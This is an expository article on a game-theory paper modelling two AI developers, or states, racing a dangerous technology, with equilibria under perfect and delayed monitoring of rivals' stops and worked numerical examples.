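# When two AI developers never stop: perfect Bayesian equilibria with delayed detection of a rival's halt

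## The race, its payoffs and what each firm can see

A technology race under a shared risk of disaster is a game in which each developer earns more by being ahead, but every advance at the leading edge raises the chance of an event that ends everyone's profits. Economists have modelled races for patents and new products since the late 1970s, mostly to learn how hard firms push and who gives up first. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia ask how far two firms carry a dangerous technology before they stop, and whether they stop at all. Their motivating case is a pair of AI developers, but they note that the players could also be states, such as the US and China.

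Each of two firms would rather stop than go on, provided the other stops too. Either can stop on its own, but the other notices only after a delay. The problem is to find when both can keep going forever because neither can see the other well enough, with each acting sensibly given what the other does.

The heads of two AI companies described something close to this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Hashim, in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, thought it increasingly unlikely that governments would provide one. Public remarks are weak evidence of what a company would do, and Fudenberg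 and Koh use them only as motivation. The firms in their model cannot sign a contract, so a firm can only stop and wait for its rival to find out.

Fudenberg and Koh dated the first version of the paper 31 July 2026 and a revision 17 August. The revision adds a proposition early on, so the result that both firms may race forever is Proposition 7 in the July version and Proposition 8 in the August one. It also replaces the term "perfect transparency" with "perfect monitoring". MIT Economics' *Working Papers* page lists the paper under November 2026, which suggests a later revision, where the proposition numbers may have changed again.

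### Two firms and one hazard

Both firms start at technology level zero and advance at unit speed, so a firm's level equals the time it has spent in the race. Each firm decides only when to stop. It cannot slow down or spend more on safety, unlike the developers in the older race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), who choose how much safety to give up for speed. Stopping is irreversible. Fudenberg and Koh defend this assumption on the grounds that a firm would have to rebuild its teams, infrastructure and organisational capacity before it could restart. Firm $i$ stops at date $\tau_i$, with $\tau_i=\infty$ if it never stops.

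At every moment firm $i$ earns a flow profit $\pi(t_i,t_j)$, which rises with its own technology level $t_i$ and falls with its rival's level $t_j$. A firm that has stopped keeps selling what it has built, but its profit shrinks as long as its rival advances.

Disaster arrives at a hazard rate $\lambda$ that depends only on the frontier, the technology level of the more advanced firm, so a second firm close behind the leader adds no risk. If only one firm stops, the frontier still moves and the hazard remains. The hazard drops to zero once both have stopped. One interpretation is that disaster strikes if the frontier crosses some unknown technology level.

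With a common discount rate $r$, the expected payoff of firm $i$ is

$$U_i(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\int_0^\infty e^{-rs-\Lambda_s}\;\pi\big(\min(s,\tau_i),\,\min(s,\tau_j)\big)\,ds,$$

$$\Lambda_s=\int_0^{\min(s,\,\max(\tau_1,\tau_2))}\lambda(u)\,du .$$

The factor $e^{-rs}$ discounts profits earned at date $s$. The factor $e^{-\Lambda_s}$ is the probability that no disaster has happened by then; $\Lambda_s$ adds up the hazard over time and stops growing once the later of the two firms has stopped. The minimums inside $\pi$ keep each firm's technology at the level where it stopped. Profits after a disaster are zero, so the formula omits them.

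Suppose firm 1 stops at date 3 and firm 2 at date 5. Until date 3, both earn $\pi(s,s)$ at each date $s$. Because firm 1 stops first, its profit falls from $\pi(3,3)$ to $\pi(3,5)$ over the next two units of time, while it bears the full hazard of a frontier it no longer advances. If the industry survives to date 5, firm 1 then earns $\pi(3,5)$ forever, which is worth $\pi(3,5)/r$ at that date. If neither firm ever stops, and the hazard is positive at some level and never falls afterwards, $\Lambda_s$ grows without limit and disaster is certain.

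Two features of the payoff deserve some suspicion. First, only developing the technology creates risk, so a system already on the market is harmless by assumption. Fudenberg and Koh treat risk that persists after stopping, and risk that grows with the number of firms at the frontier, in an online appendix. Second, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. Their leading interpretation of a disaster is the extinction of the industry, for example through loss of control over a self-improving AI or a pathogen built with AI's help. The payoff excludes harm to anyone outside the two firms. A firm that gave weight to such harm would act as if it had more to lose from a disaster, and would be more willing to stop.

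### The assumptions and what they exclude

The hazard never falls as the frontier advances. It can be constant, which corresponds to an unknown threshold with an exponential distribution. In that case, having advanced safely so far gives no information about the next step. This assumption excludes technologies that become safer as they advance, for instance because safety research progresses faster than capability.

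Profits are smooth, strictly positive and log-supermodular. Log-supermodular means that the proportional gain a firm gets from its own progress does not shrink when its rival's level is higher. In symbols, $D_{ij}\log\pi\ge 0$, where $D_i$ is the derivative in the firm's own technology and $D_{ij}$ is the derivative in both. Any profit function that is a product, or a sum, of an own-technology part and a rival-technology part satisfies this condition. Fudenberg and Koh need it to show that if a firm level with its rival finds further progress not worth the risk, then so does a firm at the same level whose rival stopped earlier.

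Single crossing requires the proportional gain from scaling minus the hazard, $D_i\log\pi(t_i,t_j)-\lambda(t_i)$, to keep falling as the firm pulls ahead, with the rival's level fixed. Once the hazard exceeds the proportional gain, it therefore continues to do so, and the firm has a single best stopping date. Diminishing proportional returns and a hazard that does not fall are sufficient if at least one of the two conditions holds strictly.

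Integrability is a technical condition. It requires a firm's expected profits to be finite after accounting for discounting and the chance of disaster, even in the most favorable case, where its rival never leaves level zero. Without this condition, comparing stopping with racing forever could mean comparing two infinite values.

For the game with hidden stops, Fudenberg and Koh add one more condition, diagonal single crossing. When the two firms advance side by side, the difference $D_i\log\pi(t,t)-\lambda(t)$ must also cross zero only once, from above. The earlier condition does not guarantee this, because under log-supermodularity the rival's progress can push a firm's own proportional gain back up. With the extra condition, once a certain date has passed, a firm that learns of its rival's stop will always want to stop too.

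### The frozen-rival threshold

That date comes from a deliberately simple problem. Both firms have reached level $t$. One of them imagines that its rival's technology will stay at $t$ whatever happens, and asks how much longer to continue. If it goes on alone until $\tau$ and then stops, it expects

$$R_t(\tau)=\int_t^\tau e^{-\int_t^s (r+\lambda(z))\,dz}\,\pi(s,t)\,ds+e^{-\int_t^\tau (r+\lambda(z))\,dz}\,\frac{\pi(\tau,t)}{r}.$$

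The first term is profit earned while still developing, and the second is the safe stream from $\tau$ onwards. Now let the firm put off its stop by an instant. It earns an extra slice of flow, $\pi$. Its final stream, $\pi/r$, becomes larger by $D_i\pi/r$ because the technology is better, and loses $(r+\lambda)\pi/r$ because it starts later and may never start. The extra slice of flow exactly cancels the loss from discounting, which leaves

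$$\frac{dR_t}{d\tau}=e^{-\int_t^\tau (r+\lambda(z))\,dz}\;\frac{\pi(\tau,t)}{r}\,\big[D_i\log\pi(\tau,t)-\lambda(\tau)\big].$$

Everything outside the bracket is positive, so the expression has the same sign as the bracket. The firm should therefore continue while the proportional gain from scaling exceeds the hazard, and then stop. If one more month of development would permanently raise profits by 5%, the firm should continue if that month carries a 3% chance of disaster but stop if it carries a 6% chance. The discount rate no longer appears, so under this rule a patient firm and an impatient one stop at the same date.

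The frozen-rival threshold $\tau^R$ is the first date at which a firm level with its rival would stop at once:

$$\tau^R=\inf\{t\ge 0:\; D_i\log\pi(t,t)\le\lambda(t)\}.$$

One of the paper's examples shows how rivalry raises the threshold. The firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm's own prize grows at rate 0.3 with its technology, and its share is $e^{\gamma t_i}/(e^{\gamma t_1}+e^{\gamma t_2})$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly customers reward a lead. When the firms are level, the proportional gain from scaling is $0.3+\gamma/2$. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at rate 0.4. If the prize always splits evenly ($\gamma=0$), the threshold is $\ln(1.5)/0.4$, about 1.0. At $\gamma=1$ it is $\ln(4)/0.4$, about 3.5. The hazard function is the same in both cases, but at $\gamma=1$ the firms go on until the hazard is 0.8 instead of 0.3 because each hopes to take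 customers from the other.

The firm in this problem is too optimistic about continuing, since a real rival would probably advance too and reduce its profits. It is also optimistic about stopping, because it counts on a safe and permanent profit stream worth $\pi(t,t)/r$, which it gets only if the rival stops at the same moment. When every stop is visible, the optimism about stopping turns out to be justified past $\tau^R$, so the threshold is an upper bound on the frontier, but this argument fails when stops are hidden.

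### Threats that a firm would not carry out

A stripped-down version of the race shows what an equilibrium has to rule out. Take exponential profits, $\pi(t_i,t_j)=e^{\alpha t_i-\beta t_j}$, with the values that Fudenberg and Koh use in their figures: $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$, a constant hazard $\lambda=1$ and $r=0.1$. The hazard is above the proportional gain $\alpha$ from the start, so $\tau^R=0$. (This is a boundary case of single crossing, because the difference between gain and hazard is constant. The paper's text also asks for $r>\alpha-\beta$, which these values break, but the payoffs below are finite all the same.) Let each firm choose only between stopping now and never stopping. Integrating the flow gives a firm's expected payoff, in units of its current profit:

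| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops now | 10 | 0.74 |
| Firm never stops | 1.67 | 1.18 |

Each firm does best by matching the other's choice. Both stopping and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone, but the payoff from both racing is less than an eighth of the payoff from both stopping. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

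Now suppose firm 1 moves first and firm 2 sees its move. If firm 2's strategy is to race forever whatever firm 1 does, firm 1's best reply is to race, which yields 1.18 instead of the 0.74 it would get by stopping. This pair of strategies is still a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a threat that firm 2 would not carry out. If firm 1 did stop, firm 2 would get 10 by stopping and 1.67 by racing, so it would stop too.

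Subgame-perfect equilibrium removes such cases. It requires each firm's strategy to be optimal from every point in the game onwards, including points that play would never reach if both firms followed their strategies. Firm 2 must therefore plan to stop once firm 1 has stopped. Firm 1 foresees this, stops, and gets 10. The test works because firm 2 always knows where it is in the game.

### What a firm sees when stops are hidden

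Under delayed monitoring, a firm does not always know whether its rival has stopped. When the rival stops, the firm receives a signal after a random lag, which is exponentially distributed with rate $\omega$, the detection rate. The probability that a stop is still undetected after a time $x$ is $e^{-\omega x}$, and the mean lag is $1/\omega$. If time is measured in years and $\omega=2$, a stop takes six months to detect on average, and about one in seven is still undetected after a year. As $\omega$ goes to infinity, the game approaches perfect monitoring.

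The signal is conclusive because it arrives only if the rival has stopped. A firm that keeps developing for long enough will eventually detect any stop by its rival, but the signal does not tell it when the stop occurred. No signal measures how capable the rival's systems are, and before detection the firm has only the absence of a signal to go on. Fudenberg and Koh sometimes write of "noisy monitoring", but the only noise is the delay in detection. The model does not cover an inspector who might mistake a hidden data centre for an idle one, or the reverse.

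A firm's decision can depend only on whether and when a signal has arrived and on its own private randomisation. A firm's flow profit depends on its rival's technology, so a firm that could measure its own profit precisely would notice immediately that the rival had stopped advancing. The model works only if firms cannot learn this from their profits in time to act on it. A firm also cannot credibly announce that it has stopped. If the rival could verify the announcement immediately, the firms would be back under perfect monitoring.

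In Fudenberg and Koh's July version, a strategy consists of a concession plan, which sets when a firm stops if it has received no signal, and a response plan, which sets when it stops after a signal. Either plan may be random.

### Why beliefs enter

A firm that is still developing and has heard nothing is at a no-signal history. Its rival may be racing beside it, or may have stopped yesterday. In the table above, stopping now is worth 10 in one column and 0.74 in the other, so the firm cannot tell whether stopping is optimal until it has put a probability on each. With $q$ for the probability that the rival has just stopped unseen, and the remaining probability on a rival that never will, stopping beats racing forever once $q$ exceeds about 5%. (A real firm has a third course, to go on until a signal arrives and then stop.)

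Perfect Bayesian equilibrium supplies the missing probabilities. Strategies must be optimal after every history given the firm's beliefs, and beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies. Suppose the rival's strategy is to stop at date $c$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to race forever. A firm that has heard nothing by a later date $t$ then believes that the rival has stopped with probability

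$$\frac{p\,e^{-\omega(t-c)}}{1-p+p\,e^{-\omega(t-c)}}.$$

If $p$ is one half, this falls to 27% after one mean lag of silence and to about 5% after three. The firm learns nothing about its rival from the absence of a disaster, because the firm is itself at the frontier and the hazard is the same whether or not the rival is still running.

If instead the rival's strategy is never to stop, $p$ is zero, and the formula gives zero at every date. Because the firm expects silence, it never has grounds to suspect a hidden stop, however long the race lasts. This allows an equilibrium that perfect monitoring would rule out.

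Bayes' rule does not determine the firm's belief in one case, when both strategies are never to stop and a signal arrives anyway, because the firm gave that event probability zero. The signal is conclusive, so the firm knows its rival has stopped, but it may hold any belief about when. Before $\tau^R$ that belief can matter, because an earlier stop means a less advanced rival, and the firm's best response depends on the rival's level. After $\tau^R$, diagonal single crossing makes it best to stop at once, whatever the firm believes about the date. To prove that racing forever can be an equilibrium, Fudenberg and Koh assume the firm believes its rival stopped at the moment the signal arrived.

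## Every stop is seen at once

When each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, neither has to guess about hidden stops, so subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strong enough test. Fudenberg and Koh use this case as their benchmark and prove that if the frozen-rival threshold $\tau^R$ is finite, the frontier never passes it in any equilibrium. It is then never an equilibrium for both firms to plan to develop forever. If the same firms do race forever when stops are hidden, the cause is the delay in detection.

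### Why no firm goes past the threshold

The proof works backwards from the point at which only one firm is left. Suppose the frontier has reached $\tau^R$ without a disaster, and the rival stopped earlier, at some level $y\le\tau^R$. Nothing will change $y$ any more, so the remaining firm really does face a frozen rival. At any level $x\ge\tau^R$,

$$D_i\log\pi(x,y)\;\le\;D_i\log\pi(x,\tau^R)\;\le\;\lambda(x).$$

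The left-hand inequality holds by log-supermodularity, since the next step brings a smaller proportional gain when the rival is less advanced. The right-hand inequality follows from the definition of $\tau^R$ and single crossing, and it is strict beyond $\tau^R$. The added risk of continuing past $\tau^R$ therefore outweighs the added profit, so the remaining firm stops there.

Suppose both firms are still developing at $\tau^R$, and firm 1 stops. Firm 2 sees this at once. It is now the only firm still developing, with a rival fixed at $\tau^R$, so it stops too. The hazard drops to zero before firm 2 gains any lead, and firm 1 collects a safe stream worth $\pi(\tau^R,\tau^R)/r$.

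Firm 1 has to compare that with going on to some later date $\sigma$. The best it could hope for is that firm 2's technology stays at $\tau^R$ and that the hazard ends the moment firm 1 stops. In that case it would get $R_{\tau^R}(\sigma)$, the frozen-rival payoff. In practice firm 2 may advance as well, which lowers firm 1's profit, and may keep the frontier moving after firm 1 has stopped. So

$$\text{payoff from going on to }\sigma\;\le\;R_{\tau^R}(\sigma)\;<\;\frac{\pi(\tau^R,\tau^R)}{r}\;=\;\text{payoff from stopping at }\tau^R .$$

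Firm 1 does strictly better by stopping. This is true however the rival's play turns out, so it also holds when firms choose their stopping dates at random. The same backward reasoning applies to more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop and that the last one left will want to stop.

The equality at the right-hand end of the chain requires firm 2 to observe the stop immediately. If firm 2 notices only after a lag, it keeps developing in the meantime. Firm 1's profit shrinks and the hazard continues, so stopping is worth less than $\pi(\tau^R,\tau^R)/r$. Continuing is also worth less than that, so the chain no longer establishes which is better. The rest of the proof still holds with a lag, because past $\tau^R$ a firm that knows its rival has stopped still wants to stop.

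The proof also depends on stops being permanent. If firm 1 could resume, firm 2 would no longer face a rival that is certain to stay stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could then keep a race going beyond $\tau^R$. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a different model in which firms can pause and restart.

### Why the frontier gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it

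Competition also sets a minimum. Let $\underline\tau$ be the date at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left level zero:

$$\underline\tau=\inf\{t\ge 0:\;D_i\log\pi(t,0)\le\lambda(t)\}.$$

Fudenberg and Koh call this the stopping point of a monopolist, although the rival at level zero may still have customers. They show that in every equilibrium the frontier reaches at least $\underline\tau$.

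If the firms stop at different dates, the last to stop has a rival at level zero or higher. By log-supermodularity, a more advanced rival can only raise that firm's proportional gain from continuing, so the firm goes at least as far as the monopolist. The frontier could therefore end up below $\underline\tau$ only if both firms stopped at the same date $t<\underline\tau$.

Suppose both firms stop at the same date $t$ with positive probability. Because they randomise independently, each must put positive probability on stopping at exactly $t$. Now suppose firm 1 waits slightly longer instead. If firm 2 stops at $t$, firm 1 is alone in the race and can continue to the date it likes best, which is strictly better than having stopped at $t$. If firm 2 does not stop, firm 1's loss from waiting shrinks to zero as the wait gets shorter. A short enough wait therefore raises firm 1's expected payoff,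 so the supposed equilibrium fails.

The equilibrium frontier thus lies between a floor $\underline\tau$ and a ceiling $\tau^R$. The two coincide at a positive, finite date only if the rival's level does not affect a firm's proportional gain at that date. Exponential profits $e^{\alpha t_i-\beta t_j}$ have this property because the proportional gain is always $\alpha$. If the hazard also starts below $\alpha$ and rises through it, both firms stop at $\tau^R$ in every equilibrium.

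### Stopping apart or together

Between the floor and the ceiling, the firms can stop in only two ways: at different dates, both strictly before $\tau^R$, or together at exactly $\tau^R$.

The waiting argument rules out a joint stop before $\tau^R$, because until then a firm whose rival has just stopped always wants to continue alone. Nor can one firm stop early while the other continues to $\tau^R$, because the early stopper would do better to wait until $\tau^R$ too. If its rival stopped first, it would have better technology, a weaker rival and a shorter period of risk. If not, both would stop at $\tau^R$, and it would have better technology at no extra risk, because its rival would have taken the frontier that far anyway.

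Which pattern occurs depends on what a firm earns by stopping first or second. Write $\chi(s)$ for the date at which a firm does best to stop when its rival has stopped at $s$, and define

$$L(s)=U_1(s,\chi(s)),\qquad F(s)=U_1(\chi(s),s).$$

$L(s)$ is the payoff from stopping first at date $s$, and $F(s)$ is the payoff from stopping second after a rival that stopped at $s$. Before $\tau^R$, $F(s)$ is always larger than $L(s)$. Both roles carry the same risk, since the frontier ends at $\chi(s)$ either way, but the firm that stops second finishes ahead. At $\tau^R$ the two payoffs are equal.

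An equilibrium with a joint stop at $\tau^R$ exists if and only if

$$L(\tau^R)\ge L(s)\quad\text{for every }s<\tau^R .$$

The condition is necessary because a firm can always stop first at $s$, with its rival responding at $\chi(s)$, and would do so if $L(s)$ exceeded $L(\tau^R)$. The condition is sufficient because, when it holds, neither firm gains by stopping earlier. When the inequality is strict at every $s$, all equilibria have the joint stop.

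That last claim needs a longer argument, since a firm might stop early for fear of what its rival will do later. Suppose firm 1 stops first at $x_0<\tau^R$ in some equilibrium. It could instead wait until $\tau^R$, and it would choose not to only if firm 2 might stop first at some later date $x_1$ with $F(x_1)\le L(x_0)$, leaving firm 1 no better off than if it had stopped at $x_0$. But firm 2 earns only $L(x_1)$ by stopping at $x_1$, which is less than $F(x_1)$, so firm 2 must fear that firm 1 will stop at an even later date. Repeating the argument gives a sequence of ever later dates with ever lower values of $L$. The dates cannot converge to a point before $\tau^R$, because $F$ is strictly above $L$ there. They cannot converge to $\tau^R$ either, because $L$ would then have fallen to $L(\tau^R)$ from a higher value, which the strict inequality forbids.

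If the condition fails, there is still an equilibrium in which both firms expect firm 1 to stop first. Firm 1 stops at the date that maximises $L$, and firm 2 waits and then responds at $\chi$. Firm 2 has no reason to go first, since it earns more by stopping second than firm 1 earns by stopping first at that date.

### A worked example

The earlier score contest, in which firms compete for shares of a prize, shows how large these effects can be. The share sensitivity is again $\gamma=1$ and the hazard is again $\lambda(t)=0.2e^{0.4t}$, with a discount rate of 0.1. A firm's proportional gain from scaling is 0.3 plus $\gamma$ times its rival's share of the contest.

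For level firms the gain is 0.8, which puts the ceiling at $\tau^R\approx 3.47$. Against a rival at level zero, whose share is $1/(e^{t}+1)$, the floor solves

$$0.3+\frac{1}{e^{t}+1}=0.2e^{0.4t},$$

which gives $\underline\tau\approx 1.91$.

With the size of the starting prize as the unit, integrating the payoffs gives:

| First stop $s$ | Second stop $\chi(s)$ | Payoff from stopping first, $L(s)$ | Payoff from stopping second, $F(s)$ |
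|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.04 | 8.46 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 2.68 | 5.58 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 3.38 | 4.19 |
| 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.64 |

$L$ rises all the way to the ceiling, so the firms stop together at 3.47 in every equilibrium. Each would prefer its rival to stop at the start, but neither will do so itself for a payoff of 1.04.

A finite ceiling can still be dangerous. By date 3.47 the accumulated hazard is 1.5, so disaster has struck with probability $1-e^{-1.5}$, about 78%. If the two firms could sign a binding agreement on a common stopping date, they would choose about 1.01. Each would then expect a payoff of 5.27 instead of 3.64, and the probability of disaster would be about 22%. They cannot keep to that date in equilibrium, even with perfect monitoring, because a firm that saw its rival stop would carry on. Under perfect monitoring, the race ends at the point where a firm wants to stop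 if its rival does, which is late in this contest.

The ceiling rises further as the contest becomes more sensitive, to 4.68 at $\gamma=2$ and 5.49 at $\gamma=3$. The floor rises from 1.01 at $\gamma=0$ to 1.91 at $\gamma=1$, but is back down to 1.38 at $\gamma=3$, because a firm far ahead of a rival at level zero already has nearly all the customers. A higher hazard at every level lowers each bound or leaves it unchanged.

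Greater sensitivity also makes the two firms stop at different times. A firm loses more by falling behind, which by itself should discourage it from stopping first, but the rival's response also depends more on when the first stop comes. Near the ceiling, a firm that stops slightly earlier gives up its proportional gain, $0.3+\gamma/2$, which equals the hazard there. In return, it brings its rival's stop forward by a fraction $\chi'$ of the same interval, and each unit of time saved is worth the hazard plus the customers the rival would have taken, $\lambda+\gamma/2$. At $\gamma=1$ the loss is 0.80 and the benefit 0.57, so the firm waits for the ceiling. At $\gamma=2$ the loss is 1.30 and the benefit 1.51, so it gains by stopping earlier. If both firms expect firm 1 to go first, it stops at about 3.9 and firm 2 follows at about 4.2, well short of the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh, who plot the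 outcome for selected values of $\gamma$, put the change near 1.8, but comparing the loss with the benefit puts it near 1.5.

### When the ceiling is infinite

All of this assumes that $\tau^R$ is finite, but it can be infinite. If the hazard never reaches the proportional gain of two level firms, neither firm reaches a point at which it would stop even against a frozen rival. The simplest case is a constant hazard below a constant proportional gain. In the score contest with $\gamma=1$, the ceiling is infinite if the constant hazard is below 0.8 and zero otherwise.

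This example uses a constant hazard of 0.5, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures payoffs in units of the prize's current size. At any date when both firms are still developing, each would get 5 if both stopped then and 1.67 if both raced forever. A firm that stops first gets only 1.21, because its rival continues for another 1.39 units of time before stopping. The rival gets about 6.0. By never stopping first, a firm can guarantee itself at least 1.67, which is more than it can get by stopping before its rival. Even if the rival were stopping at the same moment, the firm would do better to continue and get about 6.0 instead of 5. So neither firm stops, whatever it expects the other to do, and disaster is certain.

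This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Better observation cannot help, because the firms already observe everything. Each knows that if it stopped, its rival would take too long to stop in response. A remedy would have to change the payoffs, for instance by making a lead less profitable, or bind both firms to stop.

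The jump from zero to infinity comes from assuming the proportional gain stays constant as the technology advances. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology lowers a firm's production costs. Costs cannot fall below zero, so the gain shrinks, and a constant hazard is enough to end the race. With their numbers, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59.

### Two other kinds of risk

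The benchmark assumes that only the frontier creates risk and that the risk ends when both firms have stopped. An online appendix relaxes each assumption in turn, under perfect monitoring.

If the hazard rises with the number of firms still developing, a firm that stops makes the race safer for the one it leaves behind. Fudenberg and Koh conjectured in July that this might encourage the remaining firm to go on for longer. The August appendix proves an upper bound that uses only the hazard one firm creates on its own:

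$$\max_i\tau_i\le\inf\{t\ge 0:\;D_i\log\pi(t,t)\le\lambda(t,1)\},$$

where $\lambda(t,1)$ is the hazard with a single active firm. Suppose that in the worked example one firm alone creates the hazard $0.2e^{0.4t}$ and two firms create twice as much. The proportional gain of 0.8 meets the doubled hazard at 1.73, but the bound is still 3.47. The extra danger of having two firms in the race does nothing to tighten it.

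Risk that persists after stopping changes more. Suppose the hazard stays forever at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped, as it might if the danger came from running powerful systems and not only from building them. Stopping then saves a firm from further increases in risk, but not from the risk it already lives with. The bound becomes

$$\max_i\tau_i\le\inf\Big\{t\ge 0:\;D_i\log\pi(t,t)\le\frac{\lambda'(t)}{r+\lambda(t)}\Big\}.$$

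Only the growth of the hazard, $\lambda'$, can now end the race. A high but constant hazard gives a firm no reason to stop. Adding the same amount to the hazard at every level even loosens the bound, because firms that already expect to be ruined soon have little left to protect. In the worked example, $\lambda'(t)=0.4\lambda(t)$, so the right-hand side of the inequality never reaches 0.4, while the proportional gain of level firms is 0.8. The ceiling of 3.47 therefore disappears, and the theorem no longer limits the frontier.

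## Stops are detected slowly: how never stopping becomes an equilibrium

Under perfect monitoring, a firm that stops at or past the frozen-rival threshold loses nothing by going first, because its rival stops at the same instant. With a detection lag, the firm drops out of the race while its rival continues. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the lag is long enough, each firm's best response to a rival that plans never to stop is never to stop either, although both would prefer to stop together.

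### What happens to the firm that stops first

Suppose both firms have reached level $t$, past $\tau^R$, and firm 1 stops. Its technology stays at $t$. Firm 2 has received no signal and keeps developing, so by date $s$ firm 1's profit has fallen from $\pi(t,t)$ to $\pi(t,s)$. The hazard continues because firm 2 is still advancing the frontier. After a lag $X$, firm 2 detects the stop and stops as well. If disaster has not struck by then, firm 1 earns $\pi(t,t+X)$ forever, with no further risk of disaster.

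In the earlier race with exponential profits and a constant hazard ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$, $\lambda=1$, $r=0.1$), the value of stopping falls quickly as the detection lag grows. In units of current profit, stopping is worth 10 if the rival notices at once. If the rival takes one unit of time to notice, firm 1's profit falls by 22% over that time, disaster strikes before the rival notices with probability 63%, and stopping is worth only 3.14. Stopping is worth 1.36 with a lag of two units and 0.90 with a lag of three, which is less than the 1.18 that firm 1 would get if both firms raced forever.

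For the general case, write

$$\phi(t,s)=e^{-\int_t^s (r+\lambda(u))\,du}$$

for the value at date $t$ of one unit of profit at date $s$, after allowing for discounting and for the chance of disaster while the frontier moves. The race value is a firm's expected payoff, from date $t$ on, if both firms develop forever:

$$V_R(t)=\int_t^\infty \phi(t,s)\,\pi(s,s)\,ds .$$

The profit term is $\pi(s,s)$ because the firms stay level. The integral has no final safe stream because neither firm ever stops.

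The stop value is what a firm can expect if it stops first, at date $t$. Its rival races on until a signal arrives, and from then on picks whatever stopping date is best for itself:

$$V_S(t,\omega)=\mathbb{E}_X\!\left[\int_t^{b}\phi(t,s)\,\pi(t,s)\,ds+\phi(t,b)\,\frac{\pi(t,b)}{r}\right],\qquad b=\max\{t+X,\;\chi(t)\}.$$

The rival stops at date $b$. It cannot respond to the firm's stop at $t$ until it detects it at $t+X$. If $t$ is below $\tau^R$, the rival may want to continue after detection until $\chi(t)$, a firm's best stopping date when its rival has stopped at $t$. If $t$ is past $\tau^R$, it stops on detection, so $b=t+X$. The integral is what the stopped firm earns with its old technology while the rival is still developing, and the last term is the safe stream after the rival has stopped. The expectation is over the lag $X$, which has density $\omega e^{-\omega x}$.

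### Faster detection makes stopping worth more

Differentiating the bracket in $V_S$ with respect to $b$ shows what one more instant of racing by the rival costs the firm that has stopped:

$$-\,\phi(t,b)\,\frac{\pi(t,b)}{r}\,\Big[\lambda(b)+\big|D_j\log\pi(t,b)\big|\Big].$$

The discount rate drops out of the bracket, as it did in the frozen-rival problem. The firm's loss is the hazard plus the rate at which the rival's progress erodes the firm's profit. Both terms lower the firm's payoff, so a later stop by the rival always hurts a firm that has already stopped.

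It follows that $V_S$ cannot fall as $\omega$ rises. The lag can be written as $Z/\omega$, where $Z$ is an exponential random variable with mean one. A higher $\omega$ therefore shortens the lag for every value of $Z$, and a shorter lag never makes the stopped firm worse off. If $\tau^R$ is finite, $V_S$ rises strictly.

As $\omega$ goes to zero, the rival never notices, and

$$V_S(t,0)=\int_t^\infty\phi(t,s)\,\pi(t,s)\,ds\;<\;V_R(t).$$

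The inequality holds because an undetected stop changes only the firm's own technology. The firm faces the same rival and the same hazard as before, but with a worse product.

As $\omega$ grows, $V_S(t,\omega)$ approaches $\pi(t,t)/r$ for $t\ge\tau^R$. This is the value of a joint stop at $t$, and it exceeds $V_R(t)$ past $\tau^R$. Before $\tau^R$ the limit is lower, because even a rival that saw the stop immediately would continue until $\chi(t)$. In the constant-hazard race, $V_S$ rises from 0.74 towards 10, crossing the race value of 1.18.

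### The critical detection rate

Fudenberg and Koh define the critical detection rate as

$$\bar\omega=\sup\{\omega\ge 0:\;V_S(t,\omega)\le V_R(t)\ \text{for every } t\ge 0\}.$$

Suppose the rival races until it detects a stop. Below $\bar\omega$, there is no date at which stopping first becomes better than racing forever, while above $\bar\omega$ there is at least one. If $\tau^R$ is finite, so is $\bar\omega$, because stopping is worthwhile at any date past $\tau^R$ if detection is fast enough.

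When $\tau^R$ is infinite, $\bar\omega$ can be infinite too. This happens in the earlier score contest with a constant hazard of 0.5, where a developer does better by racing than by stopping first, even if its rival sees the stop at once.

The critical rate can also be zero, since the definition requires stopping to be unprofitable at every date, however late. Suppose the hazard grows without limit while the proportional gain from scaling stays bounded. Late in such a race, disaster is likely to come so soon that better technology has little time to raise profits. The advantage of racing over an undetected stop then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda^2$. The chance that the rival detects a stop before disaster is roughly $\omega/\lambda$, which shrinks more slowly, and detection brings a safe stream. Eventually stopping is better at any positive detection rate. A constant hazard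 leads to the same result if technology stops adding to profits, as in the example where it lowers production costs that cannot fall below zero. For $\bar\omega$ to be positive, the proportional gain from scaling must remain a sizeable fraction of the hazard however far the frontier advances.

The shape of the lag distribution matters as well as its mean. In the constant-hazard race, a known lag of 2.3 units is enough to make stopping first no better than racing. With exponential lags, the mean has to reach 15, since setting $V_S$ equal to $V_R$ in this race gives $\bar\omega=r\alpha/(\lambda-\alpha+\beta)=1/15$. Even then, the rival detects a stop within one unit of time in about 6% of cases, and those quick detections are valuable enough to keep up the average payoff from stopping first. Applying the result to real monitoring therefore requires knowing whether early detection is merely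 unlikely or impossible.

### Strategies and beliefs

For any $\omega<\bar\omega$, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. Each firm continues as long as it has received no signal. If it receives a signal at date $a$, it stops at $\chi(a)$, the best stopping date against a rival frozen at level $a$. If the signal arrives after $\tau^R$, the firm stops immediately. If the hazard never reaches the proportional gain, $\chi(a)$ is infinite and the firm continues even after a signal.

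A strategy must also specify what a firm does after its own mistakes. In Fudenberg and Koh's July proof, a firm that has overrun its planned response stops as soon as the hazard is at least the firm's proportional gain, which may be immediately.

At every date, a firm that has received no signal assigns probability zero to a hidden stop by its rival. If the rival had deviated from its strategy and stopped yesterday, the firm would observe nothing different and would mistakenly hold the same belief. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this mistake because such a stop has probability zero under these strategies.

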